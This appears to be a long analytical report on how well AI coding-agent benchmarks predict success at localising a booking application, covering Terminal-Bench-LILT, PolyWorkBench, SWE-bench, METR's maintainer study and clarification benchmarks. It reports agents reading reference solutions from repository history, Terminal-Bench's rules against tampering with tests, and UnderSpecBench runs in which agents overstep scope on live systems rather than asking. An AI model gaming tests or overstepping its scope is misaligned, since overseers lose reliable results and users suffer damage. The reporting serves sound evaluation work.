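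German and Hindi had the lowest scores, with roughly half the trials passed, while the top three models scored 59% to 69% in Arabic. This doesn't show that agents localise software better into Arabic, because the mix of tasks differs by language. Of the 30 German tasks, 17 belong to a mixed category of culture, law and calendars and only 3 to internationalisation, whereas Arabic has 10 internationalisation tasks. A German score therefore depends largely on matters such as tax rates and legal citations, and only slightly on whether a price is written as 1.234,56 €.

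The language of the request made little difference. Kim and colleagues gave the three leading models the German, Hindi and Chinese tasks twice, once with the original instruction and once with an English translation. Pass rates moved by at most 7 points in the nine comparisons, and by less than 5 in six of them. A practice owner should therefore expect much the same result writing to the agent in English or in German, since the local data and rules cause the failures.

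### How far to trust the low scores

LILT set out to collect tasks that models find difficult, so a pass rate of 63% does not mean that agents fail at 37% of ordinary localisation work. Candidate authors had to pass a test in designing tasks that challenge language models, and fewer than 10% of those with suitable backgrounds did. Reviewers then adjusted the mix of difficulty. LILT also sells custom evaluations, so it gains from the finding that existing models fall short. None of this makes the tasks wrong, but outsiders can't easily check them, because LILT publishes only samples and asks anyone who wants the full set to get in touch.

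LILT also ran a six-day hackathon in July 2026, in which community teams wrote 83 coding tasks in 31 languages, openly designed to make Claude Opus 4.6 fail. Such a collection helps identify what a model fails at, but it can't show how often the model fails.

Selection also undermines the most striking comparison in the Terminal-Bench-LILT paper. Kim and colleagues took 19 of their hard tasks and 19 hard tasks from the English Terminal-Bench, removed the time limit, and ran the three leading models with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the models passed 60.0% to 65.3% of the English trials and 10.5% to 35.8% of the multilingual ones. They conclude that reasoning brings the models to a similar level in English but leaves large differences between them on the multilingual tasks.

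A task counted as hard if six models together passed fewer than a third of their trials on it, and the three models in this experiment were among the six. Their low scores on those tasks are therefore mostly a result of how the tasks were chosen. The English tasks were probably labelled hard because older models failed them, since *Terminal-Bench* appeared when the best agents scored below 65% on the whole benchmark. A fair comparison would use one group of models to pick the hard tasks in both benchmarks and a different group to attempt them.

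In the experiment, reasoning significantly helped only GPT-5.5, although all three models wrote 1.4 to 2.7 times as much output with it. Scores on some of the German and Hindi tasks stayed at zero.

Kim and colleagues also argue that multilingual coding is a separate ability, because models rank differently on it than on general coding benchmarks. Scores on the English Terminal-Bench 2.1 can be used to check this, since other evaluators have run it in the same Terminus 2 harness. In the table, the multilingual scores come from LILT's current leaderboard, which has grown to 324 tasks. The English scores come from Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard for the four older models and from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), dated 1 October, for the three newer ones.

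| Model | Terminal-Bench-LILT | English Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.0% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.2% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.5% | 85.8% |

The four older models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, except that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro change places, and less than 2 points separate those two on the multilingual tasks. The newer models support the claim better. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by about a point in English but trails it by 9 on Terminal-Bench-LILT, so an evaluator who used the English scores to choose between them for localisation would have picked the weaker model.

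The best score rose from 63.1% in the August announcement to 73.7% on the current leaderboard, so the early figures are out of date. The leaderboard has no results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026.

### PolyWorkBench and its grading formula

Eleven of PolyWorkBench's 67 tasks concern localisation. According to Slator, they cover software, documentation, subtitles and marketing content, so only a few can be about software. The agent receives an instruction with supporting files and must deliver a finished document, such as a spreadsheet or a report. Tasks supply an average of 3.4 files in 2.3 languages, and the agent has 30 minutes for each task. German is the main language of three tasks in the whole benchmark, and Arabic of one.

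Terminal-Bench-LILT gives a script 1 or 0. PolyWorkBench awards partial credit through a score called Grade. Each task has a list of properties that the finished file should have, about six on average. A program gives the file a sub-score *s* between 0 and 1 for each property and multiplies it by a weight *w*. The weights add up to 1:

Grade = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Suppose an agent has to translate the booking application's message file into German, and the list has four properties.

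| Property | Weight | Agent's result | Sub-score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every key is present | 0.3 | All 600 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Placeholders are intact | 0.3 | All | 1 | 0.30 |
| Counted messages have both plural forms | 0.2 | 30 of 40 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Treatment names follow the glossary | 0.2 | None | 0 | 0 |

The file gets a Grade of 0.75, but would get 0 under all-or-nothing scoring. PolyWorkBench also turns the properties into pass-or-fail tests and reports the share that pass, which here would be two out of four. Across the benchmark, the Grade and this pass rate agree closely (r = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), which is unsurprising because both measure the same properties of the same file.

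None of the four properties in the example concerns the quality of the German, so a translation could be stilted or wrong in every sentence and still get full marks for its keys. PolyWorkBench adds an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, which reads the finished file and rates the accuracy of the language, among other qualities. The judge's scores correlated only weakly with the Grade, at 0.23 over 2,010 results and about 0.02 among the results with a Grade of at least 0.5. Results with a perfect Grade averaged 0.59 from the judge. In 415 cases the Grade was 0.8 or more and the judge gave 0.4 or less, while the reverse happened 93 times.

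The researchers explain that the two scores measure different things, since the judge can reject a file for its language after the program has accepted its structure. This is plausible and matters for localisation, where bad German in a correctly structured file is a common failure. But the correlation may also be lower because some missing ratings were recorded as 0. A third of the judge's scores are exactly 0, and the researchers count only scores above 0 when they report how many tasks the judge covered.

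The researchers also tried GPT-5.5 as the judge on a sample of 100 tasks. The scores moved by 0.03 on average, and the order of the top 15 set-ups hardly changed. Two models can make the same mistakes, so this agreement doesn't establish that either reads German well enough to grade it. Claude Opus 4.7 was also judging itself and Claude Opus 4.8, since both were among the models under test. The researchers keep the judge's scores out of the ranking, which limits the harm.

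### Models, harnesses and best runs

Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code had the highest localisation Grade, 0.910. GLM-5.2 scored 0.889 in Codex, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.866 in Hermes, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. With 11 tasks, the gap between 0.910 and 0.866 equals less than half a task.

Slator reports that the researchers infer that localisation depends more on a model's command of languages than on its ability to plan a long job. The evidence is thin because the three leading set-ups differ in both model and harness, so it is unclear which made the difference. The tasks also require little planning, since each has three or four input files and a 30-minute limit. Localising a whole application takes far more planning, and the result might be different there.

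Over the whole benchmark, some models' scores depended heavily on the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex, a larger gap than the one between most of the models. GLM-5.1 stayed between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four harnesses. A score for Claude Opus 4.8 reported without the harness could therefore mean either a leading agent or a mediocre one, so an evaluator has to name the harness along with the model.

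The headline figures are also higher than a single attempt would usually produce. Most evaluators, including LILT, use pass@1 to mean the pass rate, but PolyWorkBench's "Pass@1" is the average Grade from the best run, out of up to three. If an agent averaged 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 in its three runs, its "Pass@1" would be 0.80, while a user who ran the agent once could expect 0.75. For "Pass@3", the researchers pick the best of the three results separately for each task, which can raise the figure further.

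Some of the worst results came from commerce tasks that resemble the business side of localisation. Of the 30 combinations of model and harness, 28 scored below 0.4 on a global pricing task and 27 did so on a task about launching in several markets. The researchers found that the hardest commerce tasks involve currency conversion, matching figures across documents and strict spreadsheet formats, and that a single arithmetic or formatting error can lose an agent nearly all the marks. An agent that does well on the localisation tasks can therefore still get the prices wrong for a new market.

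The newest models with published scores are from the spring and early summer of 2026. The best Grade on localisation is already above 0.9, so newer models have little room to improve on these 11 tasks.

### Which of the ten steps the benchmarks cover

The table compares both benchmarks with the steps of localising the booking application. The entries for PolyWorkBench are based on the kinds of work in its tasks and the few files that each task supplies.

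| Step | Terminal-Bench-LILT | PolyWorkBench |
|---|---|---|
| Survey the code and choose a library | No: the instruction names the files | No: three or four input files |
| Separate user text from other strings | No | No, or only in a few files |
| Move strings to translation files | No | No, or only in a few files |
| Replace glued fragments with whole messages | In part: some tasks build text from templates | No |
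| Supply every plural category | Yes, in single scripts | Only where a task's grading list includes it |
| Format dates, numbers and money | Yes, in single scripts | In part, mainly in commerce tasks |
| Translate | No: the agent processes text in one language | Yes, with an LLM judge for quality |
| Adapt the layout | In part: terminal width and right-to-left text, but no web pages | No |
| Carry the locale through server, emails and errors | No | No |
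| Add a check against new hard-coded strings | No | No |

Existing benchmarks cover the steps that an evaluator can test with one file and a few known answers, but not the work that spans a whole program, where an agent might translate a database status by mistake or send reminders in English. No public benchmark appears to start with a complete application in one language and test whether it works in another.

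Several projects test related skills. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, tested how well five language models adapt times, dates and numbers when translating. The models were significantly more accurate when the prompt included the formatting conventions than when it asked for a direct translation. A score obtained with the conventions in the prompt therefore overstates what the model does unaided.

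Moving 600 strings into translation files is refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, because the English pages must look the same afterwards. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) tests large-scale refactoring. One of its tasks needs coordinated edits to 244 files of NASA's F'Prime flight software. An agent that can do this is probably consistent enough to move the strings, but the benchmark doesn't show whether it would know which strings to move.

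*LoWAgent* (2026) tests whether agents can use websites that its researchers localised into languages including Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. Claude Fable 5.1 helped with the translation, and native speakers checked the result. Like *BabelArena*, it uses localisation to build tests and does not score the localisation itself. Its design could still help evaluate localisation, because the same task has the same correct end state in every language. An evaluator could have an agent book the 14:30 slot on the Arabic site, then check the database for that booking.

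Ordinary test suites tend to follow users in the original market, so a verifier for a localised application needs additional checks. *All Green, Still Broken* (2026) describes a web application for several markets that passed its tests despite having six defects visible to users. One defect overwrote the search type chosen by a user in the second market, and the tests missed it because they only followed a user in the default market.

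## What a score on a general coding benchmark shows

A company that wants an agent to localise its booking application will find few localisation scores, but AI companies publish scores for ordinary programming with almost every new model. Most come from two families of benchmarks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. These scores are good evidence of some of the coding skills that localisation needs, but poor evidence of whether an agent would notice work that the request leaves out.

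### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests agents on problems that programmers have already solved. Each task starts from an issue, a report posted on GitHub about one of 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent gets the issue text and the project's code as it stood just before the fix. It has to pass every hidden test, both those that failed before the fix (fail-to-pass) and those that already passed (pass-to-pass).

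One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. According to the issue, the login function queries the database even when there is no username. The human fix was two lines that make the function return early if the username or the password is missing. An agent has to understand Django's login code to write those lines, but the issue already includes the function's name and a description of the wrong behaviour.

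For the booking application, a similar issue would be "The German price page shows €45.00 instead of 45,00 €". An agent could fix hundreds of such issues without showing that it would have found the mistakes by itself. The issue text describes what is wrong and the test file defines what counts as a fix, so a SWE-bench score doesn't measure whether an agent notices work that nobody wrote down. The owner who asks only for German and Arabic needs the agent to notice such work, because the request doesn't mention the reminder emails or the treatment names in the database.

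The tasks are also small. According to *SWE-Bench ProMax*, the human solution changes a single file in 86% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the version that most companies reported. Moving 600 strings out of the booking application would require edits to most of its pages.

### What was wrong with SWE-bench Verified

Some of the original tasks were close to impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes one whose hidden test required the exact wording of a warning message, which the developers had settled in a discussion the agent could not see. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators then released the best 500.

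This was an improvement, but OpenAI re-examined the benchmark in February 2026, when the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its older o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks.

This figure refers to 82 of 138 tasks that were hard for one model, or about 16% of the 500, though people often repeat it as "nearly 60% of the unsolved tasks". Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, had judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low. The two findings are compatible if the flaws are concentrated in the tasks that models fail, which is also where flaws do the most harm. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, and most of those could be flawed.

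In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One task involves adding support for type hints to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests were too wide. The fix behind one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, dealt with three issues, but the agent receives the description of only one and is tested on all three.

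A localisation benchmark could easily have both flaws. A test that requires "Jetzt buchen" on the booking button rejects "Termin buchen", which is just as good. If the test also requires prices in Egyptian pounds, it checks a decision that belongs to the owner.

OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach to draw out details. For certain tasks, all three reproduced the human fix or parts of the task description word for word. GPT-5 could see the fix, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. In one case Gemini received only a task's ID number and supplied the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers where it belonged.

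Memory helps most on the unfair tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needs a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the Django 4.1 release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, advised other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

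An evaluator might test localisation by rewinding a public project to the day before it gained its German version. The model's training data may include the finished German text, in which case the agent could appear to translate the software while recalling that text. A private application, or one that nobody has translated yet, is a safer choice.

### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro uses the same method on larger changes. *OpenAI retires SWE-bench Verified*, an article on the small technology site devtake, reports an average change of 107 lines across 4.1 files. Each of the 731 public tasks comes with a list of requirements, which is meant to give the agent the details that the hidden tests depend on.

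The best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but some of that rise did not come from greater skill. The agents worked in containers that held each project's full version history, including the commit with the reference solution. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had each read the answer in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. In June 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

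OpenAI then withdrew its own recommendation. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement, counting 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers reviewed each task independently of the agents and counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder describes one example from the library catalogue OpenLibrary, in which the instruction specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

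These flaws lower the score when tests are so strict that they fail good solutions, and raise it when tests check so little that they pass bad ones. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3%, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether by luck, from memory or because the tests checked too little.

Tests that check too little are the bigger danger for localisation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that they were the most common problem. In a task from NodeBB, which is forum software, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new behaviour. A test that books an appointment in Arabic but reads an English-speaking patient's reminder would likewise leave the Arabic reminder unchecked. In another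 task, from the software tool Flipt, the tests require an "is not one of" comparison to give the wrong answer, because they copy a bug that the developers fixed later.

A commenter on the post had audited the whole benchmark and counted 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. The commenter reported this to the maintainers and received no reply.

The Ansible task in SWE-bench Pro, mentioned earlier, is about locales, but passing it shows little about whether an agent can localise software. Ansible runs other programs and reads their output, which can change with the computer's language setting. The agent only has to write a function that chooses one of the locales installed on the machine, so an agent can pass without knowing anything about a language or a country. The function's purpose is also the reverse of localisation, since it makes output predictable for a machine and changes nothing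 that a user reads in their own language.

### Refactoring across many files

SWE-Bench ProMax, the refactoring benchmark, is closer to the work on the booking application. It has 170 tasks in seven programming languages, selected from 29,782 candidate commits made after January 2025 with the word "refactor" in their messages. The average solution changes 11.5 files. Experts, with help from language models, rewrote every task description to specify the whole change and removed tests that were too narrow or too broad.

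When the benchmark appeared in August 2026, the best result was 41.2%, for GPT-5.2 in a harness called OpenHands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 38.8% in the same harness. GPT-5.2 solved 21.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model fewer tools. All six models in the study are several generations behind those of December 2026, so the scores are mainly useful as history.

Nine tenths of the human solutions changed no more than about 20 files, while nine tenths of the attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 changed no more than about 10. The agents often found the central files and edited them correctly, but did not make the matching changes in places that depended on them, such as configuration files and other code that called the changed functions. Failed runs also took more steps than successful ones, because the agents kept editing, failing tests and undoing their edits.

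In the booking application, this would mean German booking and confirmation pages but an English cancellation page. When an agent leaves a refactoring half done, the tests often fail and the agent has a chance to notice, but an English string left in the code causes no error. Agents may therefore leave more work unfinished in a localisation job than in a refactoring of the same size, and newer models that do well on refactoring could still leave localisation unfinished.

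The comparison is also generous because the descriptions give more detail than the owner of the physiotherapy practices did. They average 685 tokens and state which parts of the program should change and what must stay the same, whereas the owner specified only two languages.

### Terminal-Bench and its versions

Terminal-Bench's tasks are jobs that an agent carries out by typing commands, rather than old bugs. They come from fields including software, security, science and media. The benchmark's team continuously replaces and repairs the tasks, so a score means little without a version number. The table's dates and task counts come from *Terminal-Bench 4.0* by Snorkel AI, a company that supports the benchmark. The scores are the best that Snorkel AI and Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* list for each version.

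| Version | Released | Tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 91.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 42.7% (Claude Opus 5) |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 67.2% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.1 leads version 2.1 of the benchmark with 91.4%. The same model scored 57.9% on version 4.0 in Claude Code. The score is lower because the newer tasks are harder and the benchmark team removes any task that the latest models always solve.

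Among current models on version 4.0, Artificial Analysis puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code at 64.8%, plus or minus 3.1 points. One task is worth 1.5 points, so the four are too close to rank. Version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis adopted in November, keeps the same 66 tasks and repairs the verifiers, some of which had rejected valid solutions.

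Terminal-Bench has had faulty tasks too, and its team has measured their effect on scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. One task asked for a query in one database language, but its tests required another (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Repairing the tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order. The correlation between the rankings before and after the repairs was 0.958, where 1 means no change. A flawed benchmark can therefore still be a fair guide to which of two agents is better at its tasks, even when the percentages are wrong.

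That ranking may not carry over to localisation. On version 4.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 19.1%, though in different harnesses. On Terminal-Bench-LILT, Gemini 3.8 Flash led by about 3 points. Judging by their names, listed in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, very few of the 66 tasks involve the rules of a particular country. The clearest candidate is "intrastat-meldung", the German term for a report on trade in goods within the European Union.

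Terminal-Bench's rules on reward hacking are worth adopting because they separate research from copying. Agents may use the internet and read documentation, but a run scores zero if the agent downloaded the reference solution, fetched the expected results or interfered with the tests. A second agent checks for this by reading the full trajectory of every run that passes. Under the same rules, an agent localising the booking application could look up the Arabic plural categories, but it could not download a finished Arabic message file from another copy of the program.

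### Would a maintainer accept the work?

A project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes it accepts, may reject a patch (a proposed set of changes to the code) that passes every test. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI models for 95 tasks, without knowing who or what had written each one. Of these AI patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests.

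Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then expressed each model's results as a share of that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower than they did on the tests. According to METR, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

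Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. An agent localising the booking application could easily make the second kind of mistake, for example by adding a condition to every page that shows one text for German and another for Arabic. The pages would look right and the tests would pass, but the owner would have to edit every page again to open a practice in Spain. SWE-bench's tests were not written to detect code like this.

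METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt, while human programmers revise their work after a review, and METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults. For an unaided job, though, one attempt without a reviewer is the relevant test. Stronger reasons for caution are that the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, that the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and that the human patches in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average. A localisation changes far more code, which gives a reviewer more to object to.

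METR also found that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgements widened over time, but the evidence for this is weak. The trend is smaller and not statistically significant when only models that led the field at release are included, and it does not hold for scikit-learn.

Newer benchmarks build maintainers' judgement into the grading. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes tasks written by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent 40 hours on each task. An attempt scores zero if it has any of the blockers on the task's grading list, which are faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports that FrontierCode wrongly accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro. Artificial Analysis, which has no competing agent, now uses a 132-task version in its index. In that version, an attempt with no blockers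 scores between 70% and 100%, depending on smaller points of quality.

The grading list for the booking application could follow the same pattern. An empty appointment list in the German version would be a blocker, because patients could not use the site. Mixing "Sie" and "du" might lower the score without reducing it to zero.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) comes closer than the other general benchmarks to the kind of request the owner made. Practising engineers wrote its 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects. The median request is 148 words long and the median reference solution changes 471 lines, so the agent has to work out much of the job from the code. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, which is too close to rank them. Claude Fable 5.1 was next at 46.5%.

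These scores are averages of partial credit, not shares of finished tasks. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. Pigott chose the tasks because current models found them difficult, so ordinary requests should go better. The result is still a warning to anyone who plans to hand over a whole localisation job and use the output without checking it.

Pigott also tested the graders before using them. Every grader had to give the reference solution full marks and the unchanged program zero. Nearly half of the tasks also came with patches written to test the grader, including lazy ones that did only part of the work, and the grader had to classify each one correctly. A localisation evaluator could write a lazy patch in an afternoon by translating only the page templates. If the grader gives that patch full marks, it isn't checking the emails, the error messages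 or the database.

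## Deciding how much to tell the agent

General coding benchmarks vary widely in how much information they give the agent about the job, from a SWE-bench issue that names the faulty function to a short ExpertCrowd-SWE request. To test localisation, an evaluator can give an agent the same booking application several times, with less information each time, and record which parts of the job it stops doing.

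### Four versions of one request

| Version | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Step list | "Find all the text that patients see, including server errors, emails and the treatment names in the database. Put it into translation files as whole messages in ICU syntax. Translate it into German, using *Sie*, and into Arabic, with all six plural categories. Take date and number formats from the library, and keep prices in euros. Mirror the Arabic pages. Store each patient's language in the patient record and use it for emails. Add a linter rule against new hard-coded text." |
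| Goal with criteria | "Make the application available in German (de-DE) and Arabic (ar-EG). Patients must be able to book, move and cancel an appointment in either language without meeting any English, on the pages or in emails. Counts, dates and times must follow local conventions, and Arabic must run from right to left. Use *Sie*, keep prices in euros, and leave the English version as it is." |
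| Bare goal | "Make the application available in German (de-DE) and Arabic (ar-EG)." |
| News only | The source code and a message: "Our practice in Cairo opens on 1 March, and most of its patients will book online." |

The step list gives the agent the plan, so success shows only that the agent can make the edits. Failure is more informative, because the agent had the plan and still could not carry it out.

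An agent given the criteria knows how the finished product must behave but has to discover, for example, that a background program sends the reminders, so success is evidence of planning. An agent given only the goal must also work out the criteria from what it knows about Arabic and web applications. The goal-only score is the relevant one for an owner who plans to type one sentence and leave. For that score to be fair, the hidden tests can cover only what an agent could infer.

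The news message contains no request, so to succeed the agent has to realise that a new practice in Cairo is relevant to the software. The message doesn't mention Germany, so only the Arabic checks are comparable across all four versions.

Testing only one version of the prompt does not show why the agent failed. Suppose the prompt states only the goal, and the reminders still arrive in English. The agent may not have thought of them, or it may have tried and failed to pass the language to the background program. Testing several versions can distinguish these causes, as the invented figures below illustrate. Each cell gives the number of successes in ten runs.

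| Check | Step list | Goal with criteria | Bare goal | News only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking page is in Arabic | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Reminder emails are in Arabic | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| No text overlaps on the Arabic pages | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Testing with only the bare goal would not distinguish the problems with emails and layout, because the agent gets 2 out of 10 for both. The agent handles the emails almost every time somebody mentions them, so one more sentence in the request would solve that problem. The layout fails even with full instructions, which points to a missing skill or a missing tool, such as a browser.

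The versions also differ in length, and Sierra's engineer found that long guidance can itself make an agent less consistent. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) suggests a control. It words each of 24 coding tasks in 18 ways, nine of which keep the objective, acceptance criteria and test command word for word. Some of the nine add only padding, such as repetition or a demand for maximum certainty. An evaluator could likewise pad the bare goal to the length of the step list without adding information. If the padded version scores lower than the bare goal, length alone does some harm.

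### UnderSpecBench: agents that guess

UnderSpecBench, the benchmark from *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (July 2026), is the most systematic test of this kind. Each of its 69 task families, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release, varies how clearly the request states the action (four levels), how precisely it identifies the target (four levels), and how far a mistake would spread (two levels). This gives 32 prompts per family and 2,208 in all. The requests that identify the target most precisely name a unique object, while the least precise refer to "the old one" when several objects fit.

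The researchers wrote the most explicit wording by hand and produced the other 31 by swapping phrases. The agents ran in isolated containers with nobody to approve their commands. A program compared the system before and after each run. A safe success means the agent made only the intended change. An overstep means it changed the wrong object, did more than the task needed, or both.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstep | Asked a question |
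|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

In every configuration, agents overstepped more often than they succeeded safely. The researchers' headline figure is that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Across all runs, they did so in 27.0% to 46.3%.

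Vague targets reduced safe success the most. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% when the request named a unique target to 8.6% when the reference was vaguest, and the share that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering safe success from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would reach shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

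The researchers conclude that missing detail mainly makes agents guess. This fits DeepSeek-v4, which acted in 83% of its runs and hardly ever asked. It fits Claude Haiku 4.5 less well, because that model acted in fewer than half of its runs and asked in about 40%. The harness also affects how often a model asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it tended to stop with a plan or a dry run. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier.

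Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but the number of questions did not rise steadily as the intent became vaguer. A missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can list the candidates, whereas a vague intent leaves it with nothing definite to ask about. So an agent working on the booking application would probably be quicker to ask which of two email templates is in use than whether Egyptian patients should pay in pounds.

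Where an agent works also affects the harm it does. The agent exceeded its scope in at most 38% of runs on tasks that change one contained object, but in 59.8% on tasks that change deployments and traffic and 77.2% on shared infrastructure. Unlike a translation file, the live database that holds the treatment names is not a contained object, so a localisation test should include a copy of it that the agent can damage safely.

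Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and UnderSpecBench has no published scores for the strongest models of December 2026.

### Whether agents ask, and what the answers are worth

Most studies of clarification give an agent an incomplete request and a simulated user who knows the rest. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to shorten the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, and found that agents almost never asked about the gaps unless their instructions mentioned questions. When the instructions allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 still failed to ask about 44% of the shortened issues and asked needlessly about 8% of the complete ones. Telling it that questions were critical to success cut these rates to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording. Making interaction compulsory raised success by up to 74% relative to working alone.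 Newer models have since replaced these, but an evaluator can still use the two error rates as measures.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) put three to five information gaps into each of 300 tasks and gave agents a tool for asking questions. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.1% with all the information and 9.4% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.3% to 1.3%. The scores are pass@3, which normally means at least one success in three attempts.

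HiL-Bench's design accounts for some of this collapse. A task passes only if the agent closes every gap, and an agent with an 80% chance of closing each of four gaps would close all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The researchers also rejected any task that models could often pass without asking, which removed the gaps that a sensible guess would fill. Localisation has many such gaps, so an agent that never asks should do better on the booking application than on HiL-Bench.

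In one of their smaller experiments, on database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the system and 11% when it could only read the request. Agents learn what to ask as they work, so a test that allows questions only before the agent has looked around would miss the question about the treatment names, which comes up when the agent opens the database.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. It rebuilt 100 paid commissions, each worth at least $4,000, from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The agent inspects the supplied files, questions a simulated client without limit, and then builds the software without further help.

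| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request, with questions | 49% | 39% |
| All requirements at the start | 75% | 71% |

These three conditions separate lack of information from lack of ability. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 25 of the 100 tasks even when given every requirement, and asking questions recovered about three fifths of the performance it lost when the request was incomplete. With questions, GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 67% and Claude Opus 5 scored 63%, a difference too small to rank them.

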